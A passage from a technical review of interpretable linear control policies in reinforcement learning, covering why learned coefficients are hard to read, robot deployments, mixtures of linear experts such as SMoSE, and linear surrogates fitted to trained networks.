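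A coefficient table therefore describes one trained controller, not the task. A large coefficient linking a hopping humanoid's left knee to its left hip does not mean that walking requires one. On a body whose left and right sides match, any policy that hops on the left leg has a mirror image that hops on the right and earns the same return. The mirror-image policy's matrix has the left and right entries exchanged and some signs reversed. Averaging the two matrices would not reveal what they have in common, because a controller using the average might not hop.

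To find out whether a coefficient matters for the task, a researcher would have to compare many runs, and group them by gait first.

### Coefficients that a steady gait leaves open

Even two controllers with exactly the same gait can have different coefficients. Let w be the row of the matrix for one motor, and add another list of numbers, d, to it. The action becomes

(w + d)·x = w·x + d·x.

If d·x = 0 in every state the body visits, adding d to the row w never changes the action. The body then moves through the same states and gets the same return, so recordings of the gait cannot be used to tell whether the row is w or w + d.

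Suppose that during a steady gait the hip angle is h = sin φ and the knee angle is k = 0.5 sin φ, where φ is the position within the stride, so h − 2k = 0 throughout. The rules a = 2h, a = 4k, a = h + 2k and a = 4h − 4k then all give the same motor command, a = 2 sin φ, even though the knee's coefficient is negative in the last one. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude from the first rule that the motor responds only to the hip, and from the second that it responds only to the knee.

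The rules do differ when something pushes one joint out of its usual position. The table shows how the action changes.

| Rule | Hip pushed by 0.1 | Knee pushed by 0.1 | Hip pushed by 0.1 and knee by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4k | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| h + 2k | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4h − 4k | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the joints move together as they do in the gait, and the rules give the same result. The same gait is possible under all four rules, but their differences matter even if nobody pushes the body on purpose, because small disturbances might die away under one rule and grow under another.

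The problem is larger for a real gait, which has more than two joints and doesn't follow perfect sine waves. A HalfCheetah whose stride repeated exactly every ten steps, or half a second, would visit only ten states. These could determine at most ten combinations of the 17 coefficients in each row, leaving at least seven free. If the humanoid repeated its stride every 70 steps, or about a second, at least 306 of the 376 combinations in each row would be free. Saturation leaves more freedom, since all sums beyond a given motor limit produce the same torque.

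No simulated body repeats its stride exactly, and the small variations provide some information about the remaining coefficients. Training provides more, because ARS repeatedly tests altered matrices that disturb the gait. But where a change to the coefficients hardly affects the return, ARS gets little information about which values are better. The coefficients then drift much like those of the humanoid's constant features, so two runs could end with the same gait and very different coefficients.

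This may help explain why the walker of Rajeswaran and colleagues fell when pushed. Its training had fixed its responses to the movements of its own stride, but perhaps not to anything else. Training from more varied starting states made their policies harder to knock over, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Some pushes may also be too strong for any linear controller to withstand.

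Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on a case where the coefficients are fully determined, a linear quadratic regulator with three state variables and continual random noise. The noise pushes the state in every direction, so only d = 0 satisfies d·x = 0 in all the states visited, and the optimal matrix is unique.

Copying an expert's recorded actions does not solve the problem, because all four rules would match a recording of the steady gait perfectly. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search*, Shin and Kim (2020) note that policies trained this way tend to be fragile once they leave the recorded path. They use ARS to train a linear policy, and reward it when a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The policy therefore has to act in the simulator during training, where mistakes that take it off the path lower its reward.

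### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) described a more general form of this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They studied linear models that estimate a mental state from many brain sensors. A sensor can have a large weight even if it carries no information about that state, because the model may use it to cancel noise in another sensor.

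The same thing can happen in a walking robot. Suppose one feature measures the torso's lean plus the bounce of each step, and another measures only the bounce. The rule a = feature 1 − feature 2 responds only to lean. Although the second feature has a coefficient of −1, the controller doesn't push less when the body bounces.

Haufe and colleagues recommended converting the weights into a pattern, which shows how each feature varies with the model's output. For a single output, the pattern is each feature's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the hip and knee example, all four rules give the same pattern, 0.5 for the hip and 0.25 for the knee. This correctly describes the gait, in which the hip angle is higher by 0.5 and the knee angle by 0.25 when the action is higher by 1.

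A controller's coefficients are still needed alongside the pattern because they determine what the motor does, whereas a model of brain recordings only observes the brain. The coefficients show how the motor responds to a push. If something pushes only the knee, for example, the coefficient on the knee gives the immediate change in the action, and the pattern does not. The pattern is useful for seeing how the body moves when the motor pushes.

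### Linear policies on real robots

On real legged robots, a linear policy has usually controlled the path of the feet instead of the motor torques. Other programs then compute the joint angles and move the joints to match. This keeps the matrix small and gives each action a clear meaning, such as "step length", but it leaves much of the controller outside the matrix.

In *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search*, Tirumala, Sagi and colleagues (2019) used this approach on Stoch 2, a four-legged robot of about 4 kilograms built at the Indian Institute of Science. Twice per stride, an 18-by-12 matrix turned the 12 motor angles into 18 points on a curve for the feet to follow. ARS trained separate matrices in simulation for trotting forwards, trotting backwards, stepping sideways and turning.

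The real joints did not follow their commands in the same way as the simulated ones, so the policy received different angles and drew the wrong curves. Tirumala and colleagues recorded five steps on the robot and in simulation and fitted a linear correction that turned real angles into simulated ones. With M̂ for the correction and b̄ for its constant, the robot's policy was

a = MM̂s + Mb̄,

where s is the list of measured angles. The coefficients on the robot are therefore those of MM̂, not the learned matrix M. If a real knee swung only 80% as far as the simulated one, for example, the correction would multiply its angle by 1.25, and the effective coefficient would be 25% larger than the learned one. Because the correction comes from a few steps of steady walking, it may also be wrong when the robot stumbles.

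In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (2020), Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues trained a 20-by-11 matrix to make a simulated Stoch 2 walk on slopes. Its features were the slope of the ground and the body's roll, pitch and yaw at the last three time steps. They displayed the whole matrix as a heat map but interpreted the robot's movements instead of the coefficients. On steeper slopes, the policy moved the feet further back, which resembles a known strategy of keeping the feet vertically below the hips. This behavior came at least partly from the starting matrix, which they had created using the same strategy.

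The three successive measurements make the heat map difficult to read. Suppose that an action has a coefficient of 6 on the current roll and −5 on the previous one. The two may look as if they conflict, but

6·roll_now − 5·roll_before = roll_now + 5·(roll_now − roll_before).

The policy responds weakly to a steady roll and strongly to a change in roll. The two large coefficients have to be read together, as a position term and a velocity term. Paigwar and colleagues found the earlier measurements essential for training and suggested that they help the policy detect slipping feet and filter sensor noise.

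The coefficients received more attention in work on two-legged robots. Krishna, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Policies for Robust Bipedal Locomotion on Terrains with Varying Slopes*, trained nine coefficients for Rabbit, a robot that moves in a plane, and 80 for Digit, a 48-kilogram humanoid robot. They began with hand-written rules, such as making the steps longer when the torso pitches forward, and used these to set the matrix's starting values. Training from scratch often failed. Each entry set by a rule started with a known purpose, but ARS could then change every entry, including those that had started at zero, so the original purposes do not necessarily explain the final matrix.

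This freedom caused problems in a second project on Digit. In *Linear Policies are Sufficient to Realize Robust Bipedal Walking on Challenging Terrains*, Krishna, Castillo and colleagues (2021) report that training produced connections with no physical purpose. For example, the torso's pitch influenced how far the feet shifted sideways, although a sideways shift cannot correct pitch. These coefficients had little effect in simulation, but they made the policy fail on the real robot.

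One would expect this if the simulated gait had not constrained those coefficients. When pitch stays small or always varies with another feature, training does little to remove a stray coefficient, and a real robot moves differently enough for that coefficient to affect its behavior. Krishna and colleagues hypothesized a similar cause, that the policy had overfitted the simulator's dynamics.

They solved this by deciding in advance which features could affect which actions. The matrix has five rows and 12 columns, but ARS learned only 13 of the 60 entries and left the others at zero. The resulting policies worked on the real Digit without further adjustment, on slopes of up to 11 degrees and on steps of up to 8 centimetres.

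One of these entries shows how a coefficient can be read when its purpose is known. In the policy for stairs, an error in forward speed changes the height of the foot's path. The robot has no camera input for the steps, but when a foot hits one, the body slows down and the coefficient raises the foot.

Despite this structure, the same entry could have different values, and even opposite signs, in the policies for slopes, stairs and steering. Because the 13 connections were chosen by hand, a reader can tell why a coefficient exists, but not what its value should be.

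### A different matrix at each moment

Recent work has moved from one fixed matrix to a sequence of them. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, criticise the fixed linear policies of 2018 for exploiting unrealistic, very rapid leg movements, and later ones for needing carefully designed features. Their policies imitate a reference motion, such as a recording of a person walking. At each moment, a neural network receives only the reference pose and produces a matrix K and a list of constants k. The target angles for the joints are then

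a = Ks + k + â,

where s is the body's current state and â contains the joint angles in the reference motion. For a fixed motion, K depends only on the time, not on what the body is doing. A clock thus selects the coefficients, whereas the HyperCombinator's selector uses the current features.

The method produced walking, running, backflips and cartwheels on a simulated humanoid with 28 controlled joints, and learned at least as fast as an ordinary network. It also worked on a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which walked while swinging an arm. Xie and colleagues calculated Spot's matrices in advance and played them back at 15 per second. Spot's stride lasts 0.6 seconds, so it walks by repeating the same nine matrices.

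Each of the humanoid's matrices has over 1,500 coefficients, but some can be approximated by matrices of lower rank, where the rank is the number of separate combinations of features to which the joints respond. Xie and colleagues found that the humanoid walked as well with rank 14 as with the full matrices, and still walked, but less well, with rank 2. A backflip needed rank 20. For walking, a reader could therefore start with the two most important combinations at each moment.

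Training also penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients in K, which makes the movements smoother. In walking, 0.9% of the signal's energy was above 10 hertz, roughly the limit of human control, compared with 8.8% for an ordinary network without a penalty.

The same penalty affects how to read the coefficients. In the hip and knee example, the squared coefficients of the rules 2h, 4k and h + 2k add up to 4, 16 and 5 respectively. The smallest possible sum for this gait is 3.2, for the rule a = 1.6h + 0.8k. A penalty would favour this rule, so separate training runs should agree more closely. But the 2-to-1 ratio of its coefficients comes from the penalty and how far each joint swings; the body doesn't require it. If the knee were measured in degrees instead of radians, the penalty would favour a different rule, which would respond differently to a push.

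The random actions used in training knock the body off its path, and the policy has to recover. A coefficient that stays large despite the penalty is therefore more likely to be useful than a large one in an ARS matrix, where large values are not penalized. Xie and colleagues say their matrices could be easier to explain than a neural network, but they leave the explanation to future work. They suggest searching for a cost function that would make the matrices optimal, which is the inverse problem Kalman studied for fixed controllers.

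## Linear experts with a linear selector, from reaching to walking

Spot's matrices followed a clock, so the time alone explained which coefficients were in force. When the choice depends on the state, a reader also has to understand the selector, and the HyperCombinator's selector was an unreadable neural network. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) made the selector linear too, so a reader can trace both the choice of sub-policy and the action it takes to the coefficients of weighted sums.

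### Eight scores and eight controllers

SMoSE is short for "sparse mixture of shallow experts", where an expert is a sub-policy. With s for the list of features, the selector gives each of eight experts a score,

S_m = Θ_m · s,

and the expert with the highest score sets the action,

a = θ_m · s.

Θ_m is the expert's row in the selector's table, and θ_m is the expert's own table of coefficients. The other seven experts have no effect on the action.

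Soft actor-critic trains both sets of coefficients together, using a softmax for the updates as the HyperCombinator does.

To stop one expert from taking over, Vincze and colleagues added two load-balancing penalties. One uses each expert's total softmax share over a batch of states, and the other uses its chance of being selected when a little random noise is added to the scores. Each penalty is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean across the eight experts, so it is zero if all have equal shares and 3.5 if one has the entire share.

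The policy for a two-legged walker has 1,872 parameters. This total fits a design in which every weighted sum also has a constant, which the published formulas leave out, and each expert has a second table, used only in training, that sets how random its actions are. After training, the walker's policy would then have 1,008 parameters, and a simple robot arm's would have 288.

The selector's choice depends only on the differences between the experts' scores. Adding the same weights to all eight rows of the selector would shift every score equally and leave the choice unchanged, so a single weight means little until it is compared with the same weight in another expert's score.

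### Reaching for a target

Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a horizontal plane. Its fingertip has to get close to a randomly placed target, and the reward penalises distance from the target and large torques. The torques range from −1 to 1. Viewed from above, x points right and y points up the page, so "height" here means y.

The policy receives 11 features: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the two angular velocities, the target's position (x_T, y_T), and the three components of the gap between fingertip and target. Vincze and colleagues concluded that their best policy relies almost entirely on x_T, y_T and two components of the gap, Δx = x_f − x_T and Δy = y_f − y_T, where (x_f, y_f) is the fingertip's position. The table shows three of the experts.

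| | Score | First torque | Second torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2.7y_T − 5.6Δy | −7.1x_T | −8.2y_T − 4.0Δx |
| Expert 3 | 3.9y_T − 5.8Δy | 2.9y_T + 4.8Δx | −3.6x_T + 2.4Δx + 5.0Δy |
| Expert 6 | −2.6Δx − 4.0Δy | −4.5x_T − 6.1Δy | −6.2x_T + 5.4y_T + 5.2Δy |

In the paper, the formula for Expert 1 gives the first torque as x_T, but the text describes a strong push in the direction opposite to x_T. The figure in Vincze and colleagues' published version gives this expert weights of −7.1, −8.2 and −4.0, so the text is right and the formula is missing two coefficients and their minus signs. The signs also differ for Expert 2's second torque, where the formula contains +3.0Δx − 3.4Δy but the figure has −3.0 and 3.4. The paper suggests that this expert balances the fingertip by using the two joints in opposite ways, but this interpretation depends on the formula's sign for Δx.

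The target stays still during an episode, so a term such as −7.1x_T is a constant torque. Because the joint has no spring, a constant torque keeps it turning instead of holding it at an angle. Going by the printed weights, Expert 1 therefore can't stop the first joint at the right place, and the selector has to switch to another expert.

The selector prefers the expert with the higher score. Expert 3's score minus Expert 1's is 1.2y_T − 0.2Δy, so Expert 3 beats Expert 1 whenever y_T is greater than Δy/6. The sign of y_T therefore matters as well as its magnitude. A target far below the pivot favours Expert 1, although Vincze and colleagues read Expert 3's larger weight to mean that it is preferred when y_T is large in magnitude.

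Suppose the target is at (0, 0.15) metres and the fingertip is at (−0.05, 0.14). Expert 3 has the highest printed score, 0.64, followed by Expert 4 with 0.57. Expert 4's score is 4.1y_T + 2.1Δx − 6.0Δy, so it would have the highest score if the fingertip were 5 centimetres to the right of the target instead of to the left. With the HyperCombinator, finding such a reversal would take trial and error.

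### Small weights on large features

The figure shows only 49 of the arm's 264 weights, not counting constants, and all 49 have a magnitude of at least 2.1. It seems to omit the smaller weights, which is risky because the features have different ranges. In Gymnasium's Reacher, the target is never more than 0.2 metres from the pivot, so a weight of 3.9 on the target's height can add at most 0.78 to a score. A sine or cosine can reach 1, so an omitted weight of 2 on either could add 2. The policy may therefore depend on the joint angles as much as on the four features that the paper singles out.

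Expert 7 provides some evidence that the missing numbers matter. Its printed score is −2.5y_T + 6.4Δy, while Expert 2's is −3.5y_T + 8.3Δy and Expert 8's is −2.6y_T + 10.3Δy. Up to rounding,

S₇ = 0.149S₁ + 0.766S₂ + 0.085S₈.

The three shares add up to 1, so S₇ is a weighted average of the other scores and can never exceed the largest of them. With the printed weights alone, the selector would never choose Expert 7. Yet Vincze and colleagues fitted a decision tree to show when the selector chooses Expert 7, which would require examples of states where it did. The unprinted weights or constants probably explain the discrepancy.

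To make the selector easier to read, the authors labelled recorded states with its choices after training and fitted one decision tree per expert. Each tree uses up to three yes-or-no tests on the state to determine whether its expert should act. The notation for the trees includes both joint angles and both angular velocities, none of which appear in the printed scores.

The trees are surrogates, so they are only as informative as they are faithful, and the paper gives no figure for their fidelity. Each expert has its own tree, so the trees can assign the same state to two experts or to none. The trees were also fitted with extra weight on rare experts, which may cause them to assign too many states to those experts.

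### Moving towards or away from the target

Several terms in the policy seem to push the fingertip away from the target. For example, both of Expert 3's torques have positive weights on the gap. Vincze and colleagues suggest that this expert builds momentum, which other experts then use to reach the target. But a torque turns a joint, and the direction the fingertip moves depends on where the arm is pointing.

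With the pivot at the origin, a small anticlockwise turn δ of the first joint moves the fingertip by −y_f·δ in x and x_f·δ in y. If the arm points up the page, the fingertip moves left, and if the arm points down, it moves right. The turn brings the fingertip closer to the target when

y_f·Δx − x_f·Δy

is positive. A positive weight on Δx therefore helps when the fingertip is above the pivot and hurts when it is below. The second joint follows the same rule, with positions measured from the elbow.

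In the state worked out above, the fingertip is above the pivot and 5 centimetres left of the target. Expert 3's term 4.8Δx contributes −0.24 to the first torque, which turns the arm clockwise and moves the fingertip right, towards the target. The term 2.9y_T, which the authors describe as moving towards the target's height, contributes 0.44 in the opposite direction. In this state, both terms do the reverse of what the authors say.

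Momentum is also less useful here than in a pendulum with a weak motor, because the arm doesn't have to overcome gravity and every step spent far from the target lowers the reward. Some experts may still briefly swing the arm away from the target, but the paper includes no recorded movements. Plotting the distance to the target while Expert 3 is active would test this directly.

### One torque in three sets of coordinates

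Expert 6's second torque appears to respond strongly to the target's height:

−6.2x_T + 5.4y_T + 5.2Δy.

But Δy is the fingertip's height minus the target's, so the same torque is

−6.2x_T + 0.2y_T + 5.2y_f.

This rewriting reduces the weight on the target's height from 5.4 to 0.2 without changing how the arm behaves. Vincze and colleagues used it to simplify their interpretation and dropped the remaining 0.2. A third version uses the fingertip's height and the gap.

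| Features used | Weight on target height | Weight on fingertip height | Weight on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and gap | 5.4 | – | 5.2 |
| Target and fingertip | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |
| Fingertip and gap | – | 5.4 | −0.2 |

In the first version, the torque seems to push against closing the gap, while in the third it hardly depends on the gap. The weights differ because holding the other features fixed means something different in each row. Raising y_T with Δy fixed moves the target and the fingertip up together, while raising it with y_f fixed moves only the target.

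A physical change has the same effect in all three versions. If the target moves up by 1 centimetre and the arm stays still, y_T rises by 0.01 and Δy falls by 0.01. The torque changes by 0.054 − 0.052 = 0.002, so the target's height has almost no effect on this expert's second motor.

Rewriting can also make a weight larger. Expert 5's first torque is 5.9y_T − 5.2Δy, or 11.1y_T − 5.2y_f, so it responds to a moved target almost twice as strongly as the weight of 5.9 suggests. Standardising the coefficients would not solve this, because it changes the units of the features but not which features the formula uses.

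### Walker2d in detail

Vincze and colleagues interpreted policies for five other bodies in an appendix. For the two-legged Walker2d, Expert 1's score is

4.3·height − 5.3·torso pitch + 2.6·right thigh + 4.2·right foot − 2.6·left knee + 4.7·left foot − 4.2·forward speed.

From the signs, they infer that this expert acts when the right thigh's angle is positive, and is especially favoured when the torso moves backwards, which suggests lost balance. They similarly expect Expert 2 to act when the torso's height is negative.

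Most of these situations do not occur, because in Gymnasium's Walker2d the thigh and knee angles range from −150 to 0 degrees and an episode ends if the torso drops below 0.8 metres. The policies' average return of 4,224 implies a forward speed of about 3 metres per second, since the walker gets 1 point per step for staying up and most of the rest for speed. A weight on speed therefore matters mainly when the walker is slower or faster than usual.

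Comparing the experts' scores is more useful. Expert 2's score has a weight of +2.3 on speed, so Expert 1 gains 6.5 points on Expert 2 for every metre per second that the walker slows down. Expert 1 also gains 12.2 points on Expert 2 for every extra radian at the left foot. The selector therefore favours Expert 1 over Expert 2 in the slower parts of the stride, even while the walker moves forwards.

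Once selected, Expert 1 works mostly like a set of springs.

| Motor | Expert 1's torque |
|---|---|
| Right thigh | −3.4·right thigh |
| Right knee | 3.9·torso pitch − 3.7·right thigh − 3.3·right knee |
| Right foot | 4.3·(right thigh − torso pitch) |
| Left thigh | −4.2·left thigh |
| Left knee | 3.9·torso pitch − 2.4·right thigh − 4.0·left thigh − 5.2·left knee |
| Left foot | about 0 |

Both thigh motors pull their joints back towards zero, where the leg is in line with the torso. The right foot motor's weights on the torso's pitch and the thigh's angle are equal in size and opposite in sign, which the paper calls interesting but does not explain. The simulator measures these two angles in opposite rotational directions, so their difference gives the thigh's tilt from the vertical. The foot motor therefore responds to this tilt, although the feature list has no single entry for it.

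The left knee influences many of the torques in Experts 3 and 4, and the paper describes it as central to Expert 3. This influence may reflect an asymmetry in the simulated body. In the paper's version of Walker2d, the left foot has a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot only 0.9, so a policy can benefit from controlling the legs differently.

### Hopping, running and swimming

The one-legged Hopper has the clearest pattern. In all eight experts, the thigh motor opposes the torso's pitch, with weights between −9.2 and −13.5. The reaction to this torque turns the torso back towards upright, so the paper's interpretation of this as balancing is sound. The motor reaches its limit at a tilt of about 0.1 radians, so the choice of expert makes little difference at the hip. The experts differ mainly in how they control the foot.

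The foot's formulas are harder to trust. Expert 1's foot torque is 5.2·height − 4.5·pitch. The Hopper's torso is about 1.25 metres high when it stands, so the height term alone would be about 6.5, far beyond the motor's limit of 1. Vincze and colleagues suggest that this term makes the foot kick on the way up and lifts its tip on landing. To do both, the torque would have to change sign with height, so a constant missing from the printed formula, or other terms, would have to cancel most of the 6.5.

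The appendix describes six of the eight HalfCheetah experts, omitting Experts 4 and 7. In all six, the front shin and front foot torques rise with the torso's height. The authors conclude that Expert 1 relies only on height, but they again seem to have judged by raw weights. Changing the height by 0.1 metres changes Expert 1's front thigh torque by 0.96, before any limit is applied, while an unprinted weight of 1 on forward speed would contribute about 7 at a full run.

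The four-legged Ant has 27 features and eight motors. The appendix omits its Expert 5, and the remaining experts mostly use the torso's height and orientation. Expert 8 has printed weights for only three motors, all on height. Because the torso's height is always positive, at roughly half a metre, a weight of 4.0 on it drives the motor steadily at its limit. This contradicts the authors' suggestion that Expert 8 lets the Ant coast between movements.

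All eight of the Swimmer's experts have a negative weight on the second joint's own angle, which pulls that joint straight. Vincze and colleagues describe other terms as coordinating the segments, correcting sideways drift or supporting forward motion. These descriptions sound reasonable, but they would fit a good swimmer just as well, and the Swimmer policies average a return of only 45. A plausible purpose for each coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the controller achieves it.

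### Returns compared with neural networks

Vincze and colleagues trained ten policies per task for a million steps and tested each in 100 episodes. The table compares them with SAC networks of three sizes. The small network has roughly as many parameters as SMoSE uses at any one step, and the medium one has about as many as SMoSE has in total. The large one has around 70,000 parameters.

| Task | SMoSE parameters (per step / total) | SMoSE | SAC, small | SAC, medium | SAC, large |
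|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 360 / 1,872 | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 168 / 672 | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 672 / 3,808 | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 360 / 1,872 | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | 144 / 480 | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 108 / 360 | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 |

The medium network beats SMoSE on every task except Walker2d, so the readable structure usually lowers return somewhat, even at equal size. Using 32 experts recovers part of the loss, raising return to 3,329 on Hopper and 7,970 on HalfCheetah, but a reader then has four times as many tables to study.

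SMoSE scored well above small programs produced by simulated evolution on five of the six tasks, but on the Swimmer the programs did better, with a return of about 280. A single linear policy had earlier reached 365 on the Swimmer, so the linearity of the experts doesn't explain SMoSE's lower return. The training method is a more likely cause, because all the policies trained with SAC did badly on this task, and going from 3 experts to 32 raised SMoSE's return by only about 2 points.

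### Other readable selectors

A selector can also work by resemblance. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, each expert is a single fixed action attached to a prototype, a state that the body really visited during training. The policy blends these actions, giving more weight to prototypes that are closer to the current state:

action = Σ wᵢaᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1).

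If two prototypes have weights 2 and 1 and actions 1 and −1, the result is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. In an unfamiliar state, all the weights are near zero and so is the action.

A reader can look at a picture of each prototype instead of a table. A Hopper trained with ten prototypes relied mainly on three, which matched landing, pushing off and turning the ankle. Training with so few prototypes from the start did not produce a working gait. When the algorithm could adjust the prototypes freely, some became impossible poses in which the body passed through itself. Closeness to a prototype also depends on the units of the features, as raw coefficients do.

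SMoSE had higher returns than the earlier 40-prototype version on all four tasks the two papers share. But those earlier policies controlled heavier bodies in a different simulator, so the returns do not show which design is better.

Decision trees select a controller through a series of tests instead of scores. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained trees in which each test compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf is a linear controller that uses only a few features. As in the HyperCombinator, the choices are all-or-nothing even during training, and only the updates use a smooth approximation.

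Each question starts as a weighted sum of all the features, and the method keeps only the feature with the largest weight. For example, with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1, it keeps the first feature, and the question becomes whether 2x₁ is greater than 1, or x₁ greater than 0.5. Here too, the units can affect which feature is kept. Such questions are easy to follow, but they can only approximate a sloping border like y_T = Δy/6 with a series of steps. In driving tasks, these trees matched the other methods or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks.

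Paleja and colleagues fixed the size of each tree in advance. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, added a switch to every question and a small penalty for leaving it on. When a switch is off, its question sends every state down the same branch, so training can remove questions that don't help.

On Lunar Lander, where a score above 200 counts as success, training removed every question from the tree and left a single linear controller. It averaged 285, compared with 287 for a neural network with 69,124 parameters and 279 for a fixed tree with eight leaves. When each leaf could use only one feature, the tree kept three leaves and averaged 130, so one full set of coefficients worked much better on this task than several very short ones. The small gap between 285 and 279 means little, because Hellouin de Menibus had little time for tuning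 in a ten-week project and had to rebuild the fixed trees when the original code would not run.

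## Linear rules fitted to a trained network

The experts and trees in the last section had linear formulas from the start of training. For an ordinary network that is already trained, the coefficients have to come from a linear surrogate fitted to it. The basic method is to run the network, record the state and action at every step, and choose the coefficients that bring a weighted sum of the state features closest to the recorded actions. This fitting is easy, but the surrogate can match the network's actions closely while its coefficients are a poor guide to how the network responds to each feature.

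### Rocking a car out of a valley

Mountain Car is a small task that shows the problem well. A car near the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left slope and use the run down. The features are the car's position x, from −1.2 to 0.6 with the goal at 0.45, and its velocity v, from −0.07 to 0.07. The action F runs from −1, full power to the left, to 1, full power to the right. In Gymnasium's continuous version, each step changes the velocity by

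0.0015F − 0.0025 cos 3x.

The second term is gravity, which on the steepest slopes outweighs the engine by five to three. The car's energy is ½v² + (0.0025/3) sin 3x, and if the steps are short it changes at the rate

0.0015Fv.

The engine adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction the car is already moving. Under the rule F = kv, it adds energy at a rate of 0.0015kv², which is never negative if k is positive. A positive coefficient on velocity therefore makes the car swing higher and higher.

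The coefficient also has to be large, because the velocities are tiny. Near the bottom, the swings under this rule grow by a factor of e^(0.00075k) per step. With k = 1, they only about double over a 1,000-step episode, and the car never gets out. With k = 10, they double roughly every 92 steps.

Suppose that a network has learned to use full power in whichever direction the car is rolling, and that the recorded velocities are spread evenly over their range. The best single linear formula is F = 21v, which accounts for three quarters of the variation in the force. A surrogate with two regions matches the network exactly, using F = 1 when v is positive and F = −1 when v is negative. The coefficient on velocity is 21 in the rough surrogate and zero in the exact one, although velocity alone determines the network's action. In the exact surrogate, as in the HyperCombinator, the feature affects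 the action by determining which formula applies.

### Thirty-two cells, mostly at full power

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* divides the states with a Voronoi partition, which assigns every state to the nearest of several reference points. Each cell of the partition has its own linear formula. The method starts with one cell and repeatedly runs the trained network. When a formula's error grows too large at some state, that state becomes a new reference point, provided it is far enough from the old one. The method also occasionally merges neighbouring cells whose coefficients are nearly equal.

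The best surrogate for a Mountain Car network had 32 cells. The table shows eight of them, roughly in the order a car would pass through them. The last column comes from putting each reference point into its own formula.

| Reference point (x, v) | Formula for F | Force there |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.463, 0) | 1.664x + 2.371v − 0.211 | −0.98 |
| (−0.534, −0.020) | 0.668x + 0.130v − 0.641 | −1.00 |
| (−0.752, −0.011) | 0.871x − 0.737v + 0.018 | −0.63 |
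| (−0.788, −0.018) | −0.416x − 0.778v + 0.390 | 0.73 |
| (−0.854, −0.003) | −1.006x + 0.301v + 0.150 | 1.01 |
| (−0.510, 0.040) | −1.117x + 1.050v + 0.340 | 0.95 |
| (−0.135, 0.043) | −0.970x − 0.264v + 0.888 | 1.01 |
| (0.054, 0.033) | 0.007x + 0.701v + 0.974 | 1.00 |

The coefficient on velocity is positive in 28 of the 32 cells, which resembles the pumping rule. But the largest is only 3.0, so the velocity term can supply at most about a fifth of the engine's power, and usually far less.

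In 26 of the 32 cells, the force at the reference point is within 0.05 of full power in either direction. The network evidently runs the engine at full power for nearly the whole trip, so a constant force would be enough in most cells. The three terms only have to add up to 1 or −1, and how the total is divided among them is close to arbitrary. In 30 cells, the position term has the same sign as the total force. Since x is negative along most of the track, the position coefficient is mostly negative when the car pushes right and positive when it pushes left. If the task had measured position from the left end of the track, many of these coefficients would probably have the opposite sign for the same network.

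The forces in the last column are more informative. The engine pushes left from the start until the car reaches about x = −0.77, then pushes right, first to stop the car and then to drive it down through the valley and up to the goal. The car is moving at 29 of the reference points, and at 26 of these the engine pushes in the direction of motion. At the other three, on the far left, it brakes so that the car can turn round. So the policy does add energy to the car, but by changing cells.

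The policy has so many cells partly because the method merges cells based on their coefficients instead of their forces. It merges cells only if all their coefficients differ by less than 0.3. The cells at x = −0.298 and x = −0.256 both give a force of 1.00 at their reference points, but they stay separate because their position coefficients differ by 0.62.

The borders between the cells also depend on the units of position and velocity. The distance between two states is the difference in position plus the difference in velocity, so a difference of 0.06 counts equally for both, although it is 3% of the range of positions and over 40% of the range of velocities. A car rolling left at 0.02 through x = −0.3 therefore falls in a cell whose reference point is a car rolling right at 0.042, and the surrogate pushes it right with a force of 0.93. A car driven by the network would rarely be in this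 state, so the recorded actions do not show whether the network would do the same.

In Mountain Car, the surrogates performed about as well as the network. Their average return over 40 fits to the same network was 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the network itself. The return is 100 points for reaching the goal, minus a tenth of the squared force at each step, so both lost about as many points as they would in 65 steps at full power. In a second task, a point has to cross a square to a goal without entering a pit in the middle. There the surrogates averaged 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network. About 13% of the runs were outliers with an average of −8, mostly because the surrogate entered the pit. Small errors matter more in this task because a slightly wrong step next to the pit can end the episode, while a slightly wrong force in Mountain Car only delays the car a little.

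### Splitting the states with hyperplanes

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its method divides the states with hyperplanes, each of which tests whether a weighted sum of the features is above a threshold. With two features, a hyperplane is a sloping line.

The method runs the network, clusters the states it visits, and creates new states by adding a little random noise to the cluster centres. It then computes the network's action in each new state. Sampling around the cluster centres keeps the most frequently visited states from dominating the fit and includes states slightly off the network's usual path.

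Next, the method fits a least-squares formula to all the states. If the error is too large, it splits the states with a hyperplane and fits a separate formula to each side. To choose the hyperplane, it tries many random ones, keeps the one with the lowest total error, and refines it if necessary. It then repeats the process on each side, which produces a tree with a linear formula at every leaf.

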